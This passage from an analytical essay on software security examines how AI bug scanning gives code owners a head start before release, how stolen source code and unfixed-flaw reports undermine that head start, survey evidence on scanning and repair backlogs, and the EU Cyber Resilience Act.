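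The second reason is weaker than it sounds. If CrowdSec's flaws disappeared at the rates in the earlier example, where the program's owner ships no new flaws, about 88% to 92% would remain after four months. Unusually heavy rewriting would lower that share, but developers can change most of a program without adding a missing check.

The first reason is better, as long as the owner fixes what the audits find. Take the release with 100 flaws again, and suppose attackers can find 30% of any flaws that remain by studying the binary, or 60% if they steal the source. Their search is independent of the owner's. The last column assumes that they steal the owner's bug reports too:

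| What the owner did before the theft | Flaws attackers find from the binary | With the source | With the source and bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Found 80 flaws, fixed 48 | 16 | 31 | 44 |
| Found 80 flaws, fixed all 80 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Stealing the source gives attackers 30 extra flaws if the owner never scanned, but only six if the owner scanned and fixed everything it found. The middle row is the most worrying because the owner has 32 reports of unfixed flaws, and a thief who takes them does not need to search. Reports from AI bug finders are especially useful to a thief because they often include an input that triggers the flaw.

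The owner in the middle row is still better off than one who never scanned. But AI can find flaws faster than many companies can fix them, so the list of unfixed flaws may grow long. The intruders at F5 got both source code and information about unfixed flaws. Owners should protect the list more carefully than the code, for example by storing it separately and letting only the people working on a flaw open its report.

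### Assuming that attackers can read the source

Microsoft said in 2020 that it doesn't rely on keeping its source code secret and that its threat models assume attackers know the code. It had an obvious reason to say so, since intruders had just viewed its code. But the policy also suits a company that lets employees read much of one another's code, as in an open-source project, because a single stolen account can expose much of it.

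Under this assumption, the photo viewer's owner would treat the missing length check as dangerous even if it were hard to find in the binary. The owner would search the source with tools at least as good as an attacker's, and would not give a flaw lower priority because the source is secret. This is sensible for closed products generally, since models are getting better at reading binaries anyway.

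The assumption covers stolen source code, but stolen passwords and reports of unfixed flaws are still dangerous as soon as an outsider reads them. An owner can replace a stolen password within hours, but fixing 32 flaws and getting the updates to customers could take months.

An owner who stops relying on secrecy can still fix flaws before attackers exploit them. If the photo viewer's developer adds the length check before release, a thief who copies the source a year later gets the repaired version. But a thief with continuing access to the development system, as F5's intruders had, could read the flawed code on the day the developer writes it. The owner would then be in much the same position as an open-source project, but without volunteers looking for flaws.

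## How many software owners scan code before release

An owner that never scans its code has no head start and loses the most if somebody steals the code. There is no full count of such owners. Most figures cover older tools, such as static analysis and fuzzing, rather than AI scanners. They also measure different things, which matters because many owners have a scanner but don't run it on every change, and others run one but ship the flaws it finds.

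### Few open-source projects show signs of scanning

Scorecard, a free tool from OpenSSF, inspects a project's public repository and scores 18 practices from 0 to 10, including static analysis and fuzzing. Its results are more trustworthy than a survey's because they don't rely on owners to report their own practices. But it recognises only certain tools and can't detect scans that volunteers run on their own computers, so it may miss some owners who scan.

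*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) gives Scorecard results for 3,248 scientific projects, and *AgOSS* (2026) does so for 66 agricultural ones. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) examines whether embedded software projects use sophisticated static analysis tools in their automated workflows.

| Type of project | Sample | Use static analysis | Use fuzzing |
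|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3,248 | About 4% | About 0.4% |
| Agricultural | 66 | 7 (11%) | 3 (5%) |
| Embedded devices | 258 | 10 (4%) | Not measured |

The research percentages are estimates based on average scores of 0.35 and 0.04, assuming that projects with these practices score close to 10. All three samples are specialised, but the pattern seems to be general. *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) cites an analysis of 28,770 GitHub repositories in which nearly all projects built and tested their code automatically, but static security analysis was "significantly underutilised".

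Many open-source projects are also inactive. In 2023, only about a tenth of the 1.18 million projects covered in Sonatype's *Open Source Security Practices* showed any recent maintenance. Zahan and Williams (2025) found in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* that 87% of 146,951 JavaScript packages scored zero for maintenance, and *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites 76% for Python packages.

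A project that nobody changes has no new code to scan, so it isn't wasting a head start, although its old flaws may still be dangerous. Sonatype found that maintained projects scored 5.9 times higher on static analysis than unmaintained ones. Facebook's developers fixed most warnings they received during code review, but only 24% of the packages in Zahan and Williams's study showed any code review, so many of them have no review step where a scanner could report warnings.

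### Large companies usually have a scanner

The best figures for companies come from Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, which records what firms with software security programmes actually do. Its 2025 datasheet covers 121 firms:

| Practice | Firms |
|---|---|
| Use automated code review tools | 106 (88%) |
| Make code review mandatory for all projects | 75 (62%) |
| Require security sign-off before release | 69 (57%) |
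| Fuzz their programs with customised tests | 24 (20%) |

More than a quarter of the firms therefore had automated tools but did not require review everywhere. Even where review was mandatory, firms might not have run the tool on every change.

Assessors interview each firm, which is better than an anonymous questionnaire. But Black Duck sells security tools, and a firm that takes part probably cares about security already. The participants are also large. The next edition covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers, or about 2,000 each (Black Duck, 2026). So the share of all software companies with a scanner is probably lower than 88%.

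Fewer owners seem to check every change. In a 2024 survey that the Cloud Security Alliance describes, respondents estimated that 54% of major code changes got a full security review. The photo viewer's caption code might not have counted as a major change. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 48% of developers said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, though checking could mean only reading it.

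The lowest figure is from Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026), in which 18% of developers said they apply security continuously as they write code. Some of the other 82% scan later, but still before release.

### Where the 81% comes from

The often-repeated claim that 81% of teams knowingly ship vulnerable code comes from Checkmarx's *AI‑Coding Becomes a Risky Norm as Use of AI-Coding Assistants Takes Off* (2025). Checkmarx sells code scanners, so it benefits if companies worry about their code. The research firm Censuswide surveyed 1,519 people for Checkmarx, according to *Survey Traces Large Amount of Breaches Back to Vulnerable Code*.

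The respondents were individuals rather than teams: 514 chief information security officers (CISOs), 501 application security managers and 504 developers, in the US and eight other countries. The figure counts those who said their companies "sometimes or often" released software with code they knew was vulnerable, in Cybersecurity Dive's paraphrase. A much smaller share said "often", 24% in North America and 32% in Europe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Majority of Organizations Ship Vulnerable Code, Study Finds* (2025).

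The reported share of organizations that release vulnerable apps depends heavily on which answers Checkmarx counts. Checkmarx's *91% of Orgs Release Vulnerable Apps* (2024) put it at 91% in 2024, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that the following year's 81% was up from two-thirds in 2024. The 91% may include people who said their organizations rarely released vulnerable apps.

The figure is also out of date. Censuswide surveyed 2,350 people in 14 countries in March 2026 and found that the share had fallen to 75%. Checkmarx published that result on June 8. Two days later, *81% of teams ship broken code* (Kinsbruner, 2026), a TechRadar article by a Checkmarx marketing vice president, used the old number in its headline. The drop from 81% may not be a real improvement, since the second survey covered more countries.

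Even the word "knowingly" is doubtful. Infosecurity Magazine's *75% of Firms Deploy Vulnerable Code Amid Pressure on CISOs, Report Finds* lists the reasons people gave in 2026, and 27% said they hadn't detected the flaw until after deployment. Thirty percent thought other protections reduced the risk enough, which can be a sensible judgement, and 30% just hoped that nobody would find the flaw. Deadlines were a reason for 27%, and so was the difficulty of the fix.

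The survey is therefore poor evidence that owners don't scan. An owner can knowingly ship a flaw only if somebody has already found it, so the 81% and the 75% are mostly about flaws that owners found but didn't fix in time.

### How repair backlogs use up the head start

*Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* reports that only 9% of organisations in the 2026 survey fix more than 90% of their vulnerabilities within 90 days, while 28% fix fewer than half in that time. Ninety days is far longer than a pre-release window like Firefox's.

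Take the release with 100 flaws again, where the scan finds 80 and attackers would find 30 if nobody scanned. Suppose the scan ends 30 days before release and the developers fix the same percentage of the remaining flaws each day, starting with the easiest:

| Share of flaws the owner fixes within 90 days | Fixed before release | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 25 |
| 90% | 43 | 17 |
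| The owner delays the release until it has fixed all 80 | 80 | 6 |

An owner that takes 90 days to fix half its flaws gets little from an excellent scan. That conclusion may be too pessimistic for new code, because the survey covers all kinds of vulnerability and developers find it easier to fix code they have just written. The survey answers are also self-reported. 73% of organisations called their security advanced or highly mature, although 93% acknowledged a recent breach through their own applications.

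Datadog (2026) reports that 87% of organisations run at least one service with a known exploitable vulnerability, which is a different sign of the backlog. This sounds worse than it is, because a company with hundreds of services counts even if it has only one such vulnerability.

### Why owners don't scan, or don't fix

The price of a scan depends mainly on how thorough it is. When GitHub began selling its code security tools separately in 2025, it charged $30 a month for each active committer, or $7,200 a year for 20 developers. Static analysis at that price is cheap compared with the developers' salaries. A deep AI search costs much more. If the same team made 50 changes a week and spent $152 on each, the average cost per task in DARPA's contest, it would pay about $395,000 a year. Light AI checks are far cheaper. For example, twelve passes over the HoF-Bench test cost $66 in total.

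Owners may find it hard to predict what they'll pay. Janet Worthington wrote on Forrester's *Application Security* page in July 2026 that uncertainty about pricing, doubts about value and a lack of trust were holding back the use of AI security tools.

Paying people to check a scan's warnings often costs more than the scan. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each warning, 200 warnings take 100 hours, even if most are false. In a March 2026 survey by Black Duck about AI-written code, 52% of respondents named manual review as a bottleneck and 51% named security testing. AI tools make this worse if they help developers write code faster than reviewers can check it. Checkmarx reports that 47% of companies where AI writes over 80% of the code ship vulnerable code, compared with 14% of companies where it writes 20% or less. The companies that use more AI may also differ in other ways, such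 as being in more of a hurry.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that a breached company is rarely liable for the losses to consumers and society, such as those from leaked credit card numbers. That gives managers another reason to ship on time and fix flaws later.

Volunteers have no sales or security budget. They may not want to learn a new tool, and a long list of warnings about code somebody else wrote ten years ago can make an unpaid job worse.

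### Free scans and paid repairs

GitHub lets public projects use its static analysis tool, CodeQL, for free. Yet when researchers ran CodeQL on the 258 embedded projects, they found 709 defects. Most of those projects could have found the same defects for free, so price probably wasn't what stopped them.

Paying people to fix vulnerabilities looks more promising. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* describes a programme that tied funding for 71 open-source projects to security work. Their maintainers fixed over 1,100 vulnerabilities detected by CodeQL, about 15 per project. GitHub chose important and fast-growing projects, so a neglected library might not do as well. DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) found that open-source projects with more funding tended to have better security practices. The researchers were only moderately confident in this result because they looked at two ecosystems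 at a single point in time.

Code-hosting sites could reach many more owners by switching scanning on by default. In the 28,770-repository analysis, projects using GitHub's own automation service ran static analysis more often than those using rival services, which suggests that convenience helps. GitHub's AI scanner for pull requests takes this convenience further, but it skips most outside volunteers' contributions because those come from forks. Scanning by default also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the problems found.

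### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. Under the timetable that the EU adopted in 2024, its duties start in two stages:

- Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.
- From December 11, 2027, they must test new products regularly, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

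Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The second stage would outlaw much of what respondents admitted to in the Checkmarx surveys. A ban on known flaws alone might reward owners who avoid looking for them. The Act also requires testing, which discourages this, but it doesn't require AI scanning or any other particular tool, so the effect depends largely on how much testing regulators expect. The Act exempts volunteers who don't sell their software. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

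The Act may already be changing what large companies do. Black Duck credits it and US government demands with a rise of more than 40% in efforts to streamline vulnerability disclosure. But better disclosure helps an owner handle reports from outsiders, and doesn't show that the owner scans more code before release.

US federal rules, by contrast, have loosened since June 2025. As Zahan and Williams note, a 2021 presidential order led the government to require its software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, and a January 2025 order strengthened that requirement. In June 2025, another order removed plans for suppliers to submit proof. The White House budget office then withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what to ask for. Even the stricter rules applied only to software the government bought.

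### Many programs, few owners

Probably only a small share of programs have owners who scan them, but those programs could account for a large share of use. Suppose there are 1,000 programs. Ten of them, such as browsers and phone operating systems, have 100 million users each, and the other 990 have 100,000 each. If all ten large owners scan and 4% of the small ones do, only 5% of the programs get scanned, but they account for 91% of all use. Google already scans changes to Chrome before they enter the shared code, which benefits many people who don't know the scanner exists.

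The 91% figure is too high if the large programs contain code from the small ones. Zahan and Williams cite an average of 180 outside components in smaller applications. If 4% of the components' owners scan, about 173 of the 180 will not have been scanned by their owners. A large vendor can scan the components before shipping its product, but by then the same flaws may be in many other products.

Counting users also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. Only a few hundred staff might use a hospital's booking system, but it holds every patient's records. The hospital benefits when Google and Microsoft scan the browser and operating system on its computers, but attackers can still steal those records through a missing access check in the booking system, which nobody outside the hospital will scan.
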